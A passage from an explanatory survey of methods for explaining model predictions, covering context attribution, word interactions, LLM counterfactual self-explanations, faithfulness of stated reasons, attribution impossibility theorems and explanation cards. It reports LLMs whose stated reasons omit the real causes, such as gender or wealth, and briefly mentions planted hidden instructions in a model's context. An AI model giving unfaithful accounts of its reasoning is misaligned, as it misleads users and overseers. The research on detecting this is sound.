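4. Use the Lasso to fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

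This is close to LIME, but without the extra weight for copies that resemble the original. Ordinary regression could not estimate 98 coefficients from 32 runs, but the Lasso can if most of the coefficients are zero. This is because the number of runs it needs grows roughly as k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that k was usually small in news summaries and question answering.

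In one example, Llama-3-70B was asked to name an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and it answered Steven Wilson. The passage about the album's release scored 7.96, and the one about Wilson's work with King Crimson scored 5.17. These scores are on the log-odds scale, so deleting the first passage would divide the odds of that answer by nearly 3,000.

The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. The first, a deletion test, measures how far the log-probability of the statement falls when the highest-scoring sentences are removed. The second makes new random deletions and checks whether the scores rank their effects correctly. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two small models, 32 runs were enough to match or beat attributions based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning, and deleting one sentence at a time. *How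 Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the same two measures. The second measure is a fair test of the linear fit, but it uses the same kind of deletion as the fit, so it cannot show whether deletion was a good way to remove information.

A test with planted causes is more convincing. When hidden instructions in the context had changed a model's response, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one apparent mistake, a model refused to summarize an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the planted text was removed.

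Linear attribution scores can mislead when documents repeat the same information. Suppose two documents give the same date, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 if at least one is present and −4 if neither is. A linear fit without a penalty gives each document a score of 4, but deleting either one changes nothing and deleting both lowers the log-odds by 8. With five such documents, each score falls to 0.5, and on average only one in 32 random deletions removes all five. The Lasso might well set all five scores to zero, and a user would then conclude that the model had not used its sources.

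Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text, as when "he" comes to refer to someone else. The method can miss indirect use of the context. If a response gives a man's year of birth and then his age, it may find no source for the age because the model inferred it from its own previous sentence. One should also expect a low score if the model had already learned the fact in training. Users can check the fit on a few extra deletions, but the basic procedure already takes 32 times as much computation as the answer.

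### Interactions among hundreds of words

Words depend on one another more than sentences do, and ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of deletions less accurately for words than for sentences. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Deleting "never" reverses the judgement, but deleting "never fails" should not. Methods that give each word a single number assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately.

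With 1,000 words there are about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, so trying them all is hopeless. SPEX writes the model's output, when only the words in S remain, as

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T),

where the sum runs over all sets of words T, and |S ∩ T| is the number of words in T that remain. Each coefficient F(T) measures how much the words in T matter jointly. There are still 2ⁿ coefficients for n words, but most are close to zero. Kang and colleagues choose the deletions using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy transmission. Here the "message" is the list of words in an important set. The method handles about 1,000 features, where earlier interaction methods stopped at around 20.

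SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions between words, needs about 20,000 runs of the language model for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this roughly tenfold. It relies on the finding that when a set of words matters, the smaller sets inside it usually matter too. Collections of decision trees learn such nested patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains one to imitate the language model on randomly masked inputs and computes the interactions from the trees. With around 200 coefficients, it reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit did.

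Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. In 92.1% of runs, GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement that one should not pull it. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of those two words with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle. That is plausible, but SPEX only shows which words act together and does not explain why they do.

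### Counterfactual edits to prompts

A counterfactual for a prompt is an edited version that changes the model's answer. A program can replace words one at a time, such as "terrible" with "great" in a film review, and rerun the model after each change. A second language model can also write the edits. Researchers can rarely find the smallest edit because the number of possible texts has no limit, so they usually report how much of the original text is unchanged.

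A minimal edit to a text may not show the effect of changing what the text describes. *LIBERTy* (2026) compares model-written edits with counterfactuals computed from a known causal process. Such edits do well when judged against people's edits, because people and language models both change as few words as possible, but they did badly against the causal counterfactuals. The loan example had the same problem when income also affected savings.

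### Asking a model for the smallest change

Wachter's program searches for a counterfactual by running the model on each changed input before reporting a result. If we skip this search and ask a language model what would have changed its answer, it can write "I would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 110" without having tested anything.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such statements on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task used two to four features with a limited set of values, so the researchers could record a model's answer to every possible input, about 1,600 to 1,920 per task, and look up the true nearest counterfactual.

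The researchers first asked each model to revise the input so that its answer would change. In separate conversations, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how they would measure its size. The table gives averages across the seven models. Overshoot is how much further than necessary the successful revisions went, as a share of the largest possible distance.

| Task | Any revision: answer changed | Overshoot | Smallest revision: answer changed | Overshoot |
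|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| House price | 96% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 36% | 27% | 2% |

The high success rates in the first column are less impressive than they look. Asked to make a house expensive, o3 chose the largest house available, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such a large change will alter almost any model's answer, so it reveals almost nothing about the point at which o3's answer changes. When asked for the nearest counterfactual, the smallest change that would alter their answer, the models usually proposed changes too small to alter it. They succeeded 14.9% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

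Mayne and colleagues investigated why the models' revisions failed. They ruled out inconsistent answers, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, where 91.4% of the failed revisions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also ruled out arithmetic, since o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test. In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the revised input, but telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

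These scores are now dated, and newer models may do better. The suggested explanation, that standard training does not reward a model for predicting what it would answer in a fresh conversation, is harder to dismiss.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues got much better results with text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). They asked ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to make minimal edits to film reviews, and to passages that did or did not imply a given statement. With a plain prompt, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own verdict on 3% of the reviews, and the largest Llama model's edits did so on 82%. Across all the tests, each doubling of model size raised this rate by about 12 percentage points.

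This does not contradict the 2025 result. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" will change the verdict of any competent reader, so a model can succeed without using any information specific to itself. The study also measured how much text the edits preserved, not how far they were from the smallest edit that would have worked.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to list the decisive words first and then edit only those. In 15 of 20 settings, this gave the best match with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. But it changed the answer more reliably than the plain prompt in only 11 settings, and less reliably in the other nine. For the three largest Qwen models, it did worse on both tasks. Someone checking the edits against domain knowledge would have preferred this prompt because its edits looked more sensible, even where they were less faithful to the model.

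### Comparing stated reasons with actual causes

Most users ask for reasons rather than counterfactuals. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

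Their method turns this check into a score. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. A concept's effect is how much the distribution of answers shifts (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes). They then count how often the model's explanations give that concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these frequencies, so a model scores 1 if its explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

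One deliberately unfair question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |

GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose, explaining that the question was ambiguous. Without the information about wealth, the question was at least as ambiguous, but the model often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline when a question mentions social identity, which may be a good policy but is not the reason the model gave.

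| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The sample is too small to show that the oldest model gave the most honest explanations. It had only 30 questions of each kind, and the 90% intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on the first kind, 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). The individual cases are stronger evidence. On one question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect.

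The method changes one concept at a time, so, like a deletion test, it can miss a cause that another concept duplicates. It also depends on model-written edits, which have the weakness that *LIBERTy* describes.

### Whether explanations predict later answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. If an explanation is faithful, they argue, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

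(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. The explanations helped least with moral dilemmas (6%) and most with diabetes (43%).

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men.

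The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families showed smaller drops. The researchers take this as evidence, probably correctly, that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. It matters more to a user that about nine tenths of the benefit came from a sensible account that another model could have written without access to the first model's workings.

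That is compatible with the view in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that these explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. The paper also warns against judging faithfulness from a single run, since the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations. But randomness accounts for only part of the failures. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an ideal observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score 78%, while the model's explanations scored 36%.

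### Testing a stated reason

A user can test a stated reason by changing the factor it cites and asking again in a new conversation. The nursing example is harder to test, because the user has to think of changing the gender when nothing in the explanation suggests it. Domain knowledge helps, since a recruiter knows which biases are common in hiring.

One run of each version is not enough to detect the bias reliably. At the rates Matton and colleagues found, the model would choose the woman both times in 0.74 × 0.70 = 52% of such tests, and the bias would not show in the other 48%. A hospital or an employer can automate hundreds of runs before it adopts a model, but a person with one question usually won't.

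*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations made participants better at predicting a model's answers and also more confident. Greater confidence is reasonable on average if accuracy improves too, but a misleading explanation can be as fluent as a faithful one.

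## How much an explanation reveals about the model

People use an explanation of one prediction to guess what the model will do with other inputs. For example, a loan officer who reads that low savings counted against an applicant expects savings to matter for similar applicants. Whether the explanation justifies that expectation is partly a mathematical question, and several results suggest it may not.

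### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. They did not mind that the numbers differed, since LIME coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

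The researchers turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input) on data about criminal defendants, credit, news and photographs. For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. In news sentences, most pairs agreed on fewer than 10% of the positions in their lists of the top 11 words. Results for photographs depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

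Some pairs agreed consistently, however. On the data about defendants, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the first two disagreed with the last two. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give the reason. They prove that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the black box, and that they differ only in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit. The gradient and SmoothGrad add small changes to the input, whereas the other two shrink the input towards zero. For the loan applicant, they give:

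| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 16 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, with a reference of zero | 14 | 2 |

The first two rows show how fast the score would rise if income or savings rose. The last two are estimates of how much of the score of 16 comes from the applicant's current income and savings. This kind of disagreement is not worrying, because the two pairs of rows measure different things.

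Conflicting explanations are still a problem for users who don't know which question each method answers. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

A single method can also give different explanations when the reference input changes. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, notes that changing the size of the masked patch can shift the highlighted area too. *GRANITE* (2026) counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they differ in how they fill in absent features or treat interactions. It then looks for groups of inputs on which the explanations agree.

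Han and colleagues also prove that no method can be best everywhere. If a linear explanation fits a curved model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where it fits badly. The linear fit very close to the loan applicant is

16 + 4(x − 4) + 4(s − 1).

It predicts a score of 40 for the reference person, whose true score is 48. For the retired person with no income and a million dollars in savings, it predicts 3,996, but the true score is zero. Han and colleagues conclude that users should first decide which changes to the input they care about, and that this choice determines the best explanation.

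### When equally good models get different explanations

Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8.0% all three did. The paper attributes this to real differences between the models rather than to sampling noise. If so, the attributions correctly showed that the models differed, but a doctor who approves one model's reasons has learned little about another model with the same outputs.

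*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, a ranking that orders all of them cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. Suppose that income and savings carry nearly the same information, so that a bank's model might rely mostly on income this year and, after retraining, mostly on savings, with no change in accuracy. A ranking that stays the same would then be wrong about one of the two models. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features unranked. Software has checked the proof, and the core argument takes four lines. If a bank retrains its model often, a list of the "most important" features can go out of date even if hardly any decisions change.

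### Predicting the effect of a change from an attribution

People often take a positive attribution to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution to mean that the feature doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines when such conclusions are justified, using two tasks. In the recourse task, the user has to say whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In the spurious-feature task, the user has to say whether changing a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects the output.

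Their main theorem has two conditions on the method:

- It is complete, so the attributions add up to the whole difference from the average reference output.
- It is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. The setting must also meet two conditions. Some reference inputs must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with linear behaviour outside it, as ordinary neural networks are.

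Take a user who must decide from the attribution alone whether a model ignores a feature. Specificity is the probability of correctly clearing a model that does ignore it, and sensitivity is the probability of catching a model that doesn't, each for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin without looking at the attribution gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The same limit holds for the recourse task. Across all models in such a class, no rule for reading SHAP values or integrated gradients has a better guarantee than guessing.

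An example with one feature contains most of the proof. Two banks score applicants on income alone, and their scores follow straight lines between these points:

| Income | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | 14 | 18 |
| $40,000 (applicant) | 16 | 16 |
| $45,000 | 18 | 14 |
| $60,000 (reference person) | 48 | 48 |

By completeness, income gets an attribution of 16 − 48 = −32 at both banks, but a $5,000 raise would help the applicant at Bank A and hurt them at Bank B. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and adjusts it further away to produce any desired attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

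The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a model responds to a feature if the changes are small enough. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even for changes that small, because they also depend on what the model does at the distant reference inputs.

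Querying the model directly avoids the problem. To find out whether a model uses a watermark, one can alter the watermark at random many times and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, the output can change by at most as much as the input, and the user wants to detect an effect of 1% when a feature changes by up to 5%. For a single feature, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five queries have a 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, chance of detecting it. For ten features that may matter only in combination, the chance per query falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000. Exceeding a 90% chance of detection then takes roughly 20,000 queries, which is the same order of work as a single KernelSHAP explanation.

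### Similar people, different explanations

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show that giving people useful advice can conflict with giving similar people similar explanations, which many researchers think explanations should do. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever a good enough result is within a person's reach, it points in a direction that would achieve one, and robust if its output never jumps when the input changes slightly. They prove that, for any way of measuring a good enough result, there is a model for which no attribution method has both properties.

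The model can be simple. Suppose its output is x², and a person needs to raise that output by at least 1 but can change x by at most 2.

1. Raising x works for anyone at −0.75 or above, and lowering it works for anyone at 0.75 or below.
2. Below −0.75 the attribution must therefore be negative, and above 0.75 it must be positive.
3. An attribution that never jumps has to pass through zero somewhere in between.
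4. At that point it gives no advice, although the person could succeed by going either way.

A version of this problem arose in practice when a Dutch railway website kept rejecting one author's photograph. The paper imitates such a system with a model that accepts a photo if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's. Someone whose photo lacks contrast could make the background either lighter or darker. For one such photo, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all gave every pixel the same value. Following any of these maps would have lightened or darkened the whole photo equally, or left it unchanged, so it would still have lacked contrast and the model would have rejected it again.

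Counterfactual explanations always point to a change that works, so they can differ sharply between nearly identical cases. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income or savings of at least $60,000. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and savings of $50,001 is closer to the savings threshold, so the advice is to save more. If the two figures are swapped, the advice is to earn more. Both pieces of advice are correct, even though the applications are almost identical.

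Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual doesn't jump if the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside it. The bank with the formula 3x + xs meets this condition, but the bank with the either-or rule doesn't. Fokkema and colleagues expect that most models in practical use have such jumps somewhere. If they had to choose, they would give up robustness, which seems right because people ask for recourse to get a different decision. Listing all the options removes much of the conflict, because both applicants would then see nearly the same list.

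### A definition of an informative explanation

Bilodeau and colleagues consider particular tasks, while Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all about the model's other predictions. They define informativeness by comparing what a user knows before and after reading the explanation.

Let F be the set of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. The user sees that the model f gives the output f(a) for an input a, which rules out every model with a different output there. The explanation then rules out every model that would have a different explanation:

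The prediction of a black-box model f at an input a can narrow a class F of candidate models to F_predict, the set of models g in F for which g(a) = f(a). An explanation of f at a can narrow the class further to F_explain, the set of models in F_predict for which that explanation is also valid.

Ruling out a few models is not enough, because the remaining ones might still be able to make any combination of predictions. So draw a random sample S of n inputs, and write F|S for all the lists of outputs that models in F can produce on S. The explanation is informative if

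Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0.

An explanation can rule out a pattern of predictions that was previously possible on a sample. Günther and colleagues call a method informative for F if, for practically every input, there is some chance of drawing such a sample once the sample size is large enough.

How much an explanation reveals about the model is different from how faithful it is. "The bank refused you because your score was 16" is perfectly faithful, but it rules out no formulas that the score hadn't already ruled out. At the other extreme, if the applicant knows that the bank's formula is linear, learning its gradient narrows the infinitely many formulas consistent with the score to exactly one.

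The gradient loses all this value if the model may deviate even slightly from a straight line. Consider

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(10000x).

On a graph, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(10000x) looks like the line y = x, because it never strays more than 0.01 from it. Its slope is 1 + 100 cos(10000x), which swings between −99 and 101. If x is an applicant's income in units of $10,000 and f(x) is their score, two applicants whose incomes differ by $3.14 can get slopes of 101 and −99. Neither slope is useful for predicting the effect of a $1,000 raise, which increases the score by about 0.1. Averaging the slope over a wider range, as integrated gradients do, would give almost exactly 1. But a user who sees only the slope at one point can't tell whether the model is smooth enough for that slope to be meaningful.

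Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative for all such nearly linear functions. Given any sample of other inputs, and any predictions for them that were possible before the explanation, one can draw a tiny ball around the applicant that contains none of the sample and bend the function inside the ball until it has the required slope. The predictions on the sample stay the same, so knowing the slope rules out none of them.

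Their other results follow the same pattern:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose slope is limited and can't change too fast; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, marginal version | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Decision trees of any depth; continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth |
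| Nearest counterfactual | None of the classes in this table | Decision trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The result for SHAP holds even though Shapley values use inputs far from the applicant. Apart from the model's average output, they depend only on inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant's, such as an income of $40,000, and a deep enough tree can give different outputs for $40,000 and $40,001. SHAP is uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, where the Shapley values recover each feature's contribution exactly. Knowing what an income of $40,000 contributes reveals nothing about what $41,000 contributes unless the contribution is known to change gradually.

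A counterfactual that may not be the nearest shows the model's output at only one more point. The nearest counterfactual is much more informative because it guarantees that the model treats every closer input the same way as the original. An exact search therefore makes the explanation more informative, in addition to recommending smaller changes.

Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation in the table is uninformative, any finite number of them are too, because a complex enough model can satisfy each one in a separate tiny region.

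### Do the theorems apply to trained models?

All these theorems are about what is possible. Banks don't deliberately train models like x + 0.01 sin(10000x), and a model in actual use might be much better behaved than the worst one in its class.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested their two tasks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 inputs. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, every method performed close to random guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, which seldom has much effect on a network's output.

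The poor results on the recourse task may have a simpler cause than the theorem. The researchers took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, which is wrong even for a linear model. In the second bank's model, 6x + 5s − 13, the applicant's income has an attribution of −12, although raising it would raise the output. Dividing the attribution by the difference in income from the reference person, −2, gives the slope, 6. Results generally improved when the researchers used the lowest value of every feature as the reference for integrated gradients, which meant this difference could hardly ever be negative. The experiment is good evidence against a common way of reading attributions, but weaker evidence that they contain no usable information.

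In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of tree-based models of heart disease and examined the SHAP values for age in groups of similar patients.

- In a random forest of 100 trees with unlimited depth, patients of almost the same age got values with opposite signs.
- In a model of 100 trees with a depth of 3, the values looked orderly and rose with age. But when the researchers raised one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell. Shapley values for other features can change with age too, and a plot of the values for age leaves this out.
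- In a model of 300 trees with a depth of 1, which cannot contain interactions, the values matched the effect of age exactly.

These hand-picked patients show that ordinary software produces such failures on ordinary medical data, but not how often. For these patients, only the simplest model gave explanations that could be taken at face value.

The definition also counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty, whereas people also reason from what is probable. Someone with good grounds for thinking that training usually produces smooth models can learn something probable from a gradient, but Günther and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can give useful hints to a developer looking for bugs, who can test each hint. A loan applicant, however, can't check how smooth the bank's model is, and can't assume good faith either, because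 a provider can make a model's explanations look harmless.

### Explanation cards

If an explanation is informative only for a model that behaves simply, the provider can check whether the model does so near the input in question and report the result. Günther and colleagues propose reporting it on an explanation card, which states where the explanation holds and which conclusions it doesn't support.

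Suppose a loan applicant is 32, earns $50,000, and has $4,000 in her account. She learns that the bank would have approved her with $14,000, so she plans to save the other $10,000 over two years. Her plan assumes that more than $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that people like her would get the same advice, but a counterfactual alone guarantees none of these things.

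Their example of a card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM):

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision and counterfactual | The system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings. The applicant should open a savings account and build it up to 100 DM. |
| Where the advice holds | It holds for any savings above 100 DM, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference. |
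| Warning | Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision. |
| Similar applicants | People under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same decision and the same advice. |

The second row contains information the applicant might never have thought to ask for. Someone opening a savings account could easily open a checking account on the same visit and might lose the loan as a result. The condition would also give a loan officer reason to examine the model more closely.

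A program can read these conditions directly from a decision tree. Every question on the way to an approval, such as whether savings exceed a certain amount, sets a limit on one feature. Together the limits form a box, and the tree approves everyone inside it. To find the similar applicants, the program takes the refused applicant's box and keeps the part where the suggested change would move an applicant into the approval box.

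Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual c stable if there is such a box around it, with lower limits l and upper limits u:

f(z) ≥ t for every z with l < z < u,

where t is the threshold for approval. They prove that a stable counterfactual is informative even if the model may be any continuous function. A promise that more savings will never hurt is not enough by itself, because it covers only people who match the counterfactual in every other respect, and a random sample will practically never include one.

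The nearest counterfactual usually fails this test. The loan applicant's nearest counterfactual, with $4,500 in savings, scores exactly 30, so any drop in income would lead to another refusal and no box fits around it. If the bank advises $5,000 instead, the score is 32 and a box fits. The card could then guarantee this applicant approval for any income above $39,500 with savings above $4,600, since 3.95 · (3 + 4.6) = 30.02. The applicant has to save $500 more but knows how far income and savings can fall with approval still guaranteed.

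A card for SHAP values is harder to write. The researchers' version, for a doctor, plots the SHAP values for age among the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. Two dotted lines show how much the prediction rises or falls when the age of each of these patients changes. The doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart, as they were for the patient whose risk fell with age. The lines come from a limited number of patients, so they help check the plot but don't guarantee that this reading holds for everyone in the region.

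A card can't make an unstable explanation stable. In a random forest, the box around a counterfactual may be so small that no applicant could realistically stay inside it, and a card that reports this gives the applicant no usable advice. Neural networks have no such boxes to read off, so the provider would have to find and verify a region another way. The provider also writes the card, so an applicant who doubts the bank's explanation has the same reason to doubt the card unless someone independent can check it. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether applicants and doctors draw better conclusions with the cards than without them.

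## Checking explanations against domain knowledge

An explanation card can show a doctor where an explanation holds, but not whether the model's reasons are good medicine. The doctor has to judge that by comparing the explanation with what she knows. In practice people often just glance at an explanation and ask themselves whether it looks reasonable. This is a poor check, because most lists of plausible features look reasonable to someone who hasn't decided beforehand what would look wrong. A better check has four steps:

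1. Before seeing any explanation, write down which features should matter, in which direction, and which should not matter at all. A loan officer might write that more income should raise the score and that more savings should raise it at any level of income.
2. Choose the cases to explain. They should include ordinary cases, extreme ones, known errors, and cases that contain any feature under suspicion.
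3. Compare each explanation with the list.
4. Follow up a mismatch with a direct test: change the feature, run the model again and see what happens to the output.

The most important matches are worth testing too. For example, the retired person with no income and a million dollars in savings scores zero at the first bank. Measured against the reference person, the Shapley values are −3,033 for income and +2,985 for savings, which agrees with the officer's list. But if the officer deletes the million dollars and runs the model again, the score is still zero, so the savings do not affect this applicant's score.

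### Choosing the cases

Nobody has time to read thousands of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore designed a method called submodular pick, which selects a small and varied set. LIME first explains a large number of inputs. Each feature j then gets an importance Iⱼ, the square root of the sum of its attributions over all of them, ignoring signs. The coverage of a set V of inputs is

c(V) = Σ Iⱼ, summed over every feature j that appears in at least one explanation in V.

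The program adds inputs one at a time, always taking the one that increases coverage most, until it reaches the number the user is willing to read. Once a message containing "Posting" is in the set, that word adds no more coverage, so the next message tends to show other words. The chosen set always has at least 63% of the best possible coverage. But because Iⱼ is highest for features that matter in many cases, the method can miss a shortcut that affects only a few cases.

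*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that clusters the attribution maps of many images. Each cluster may correspond to a different strategy the model uses, and a reviewer can look at a few maps from each.

A reviewer who suspects a shortcut should choose cases that contain it. If a network uses a hospital's tag to recognise one disease, for example, attribution maps of untagged X-rays can't highlight the tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that the attributions should be for the class that the shortcut favours.

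### Four causes of a mismatch

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model is faulty | A network detects disease from lettering on the X-ray | Swap the lettering; the output changes |
| The explanation is unfaithful | The map highlights lettering that the network ignores | Swap the lettering; the output stays the same |
| The user is mistaken | An officer thinks savings hardly matter, but they predict repayment well | Compare the belief with data on repayment |
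| The model has discovered something | A network uses a real sign of disease that no radiologist has described | Look for the sign in new patients and by other means, such as tissue samples |

The direct test usually shows whether the model uses the feature, though it can miss a feature that another one duplicates. If the model does use it, someone still has to find out whether it should. That takes evidence about the subject, such as disease or debt, which more queries to the model can't provide. What a mismatch between the explanation and domain knowledge proves about one person's decision is a separate question.

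An unfaithful explanation is easy to mistake for evidence of a faulty model. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that told horses from cars. Their attribution map highlighted a photographer's watermark, and they concluded that the classifier relied on it. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether a map like this supports such a conclusion. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did.

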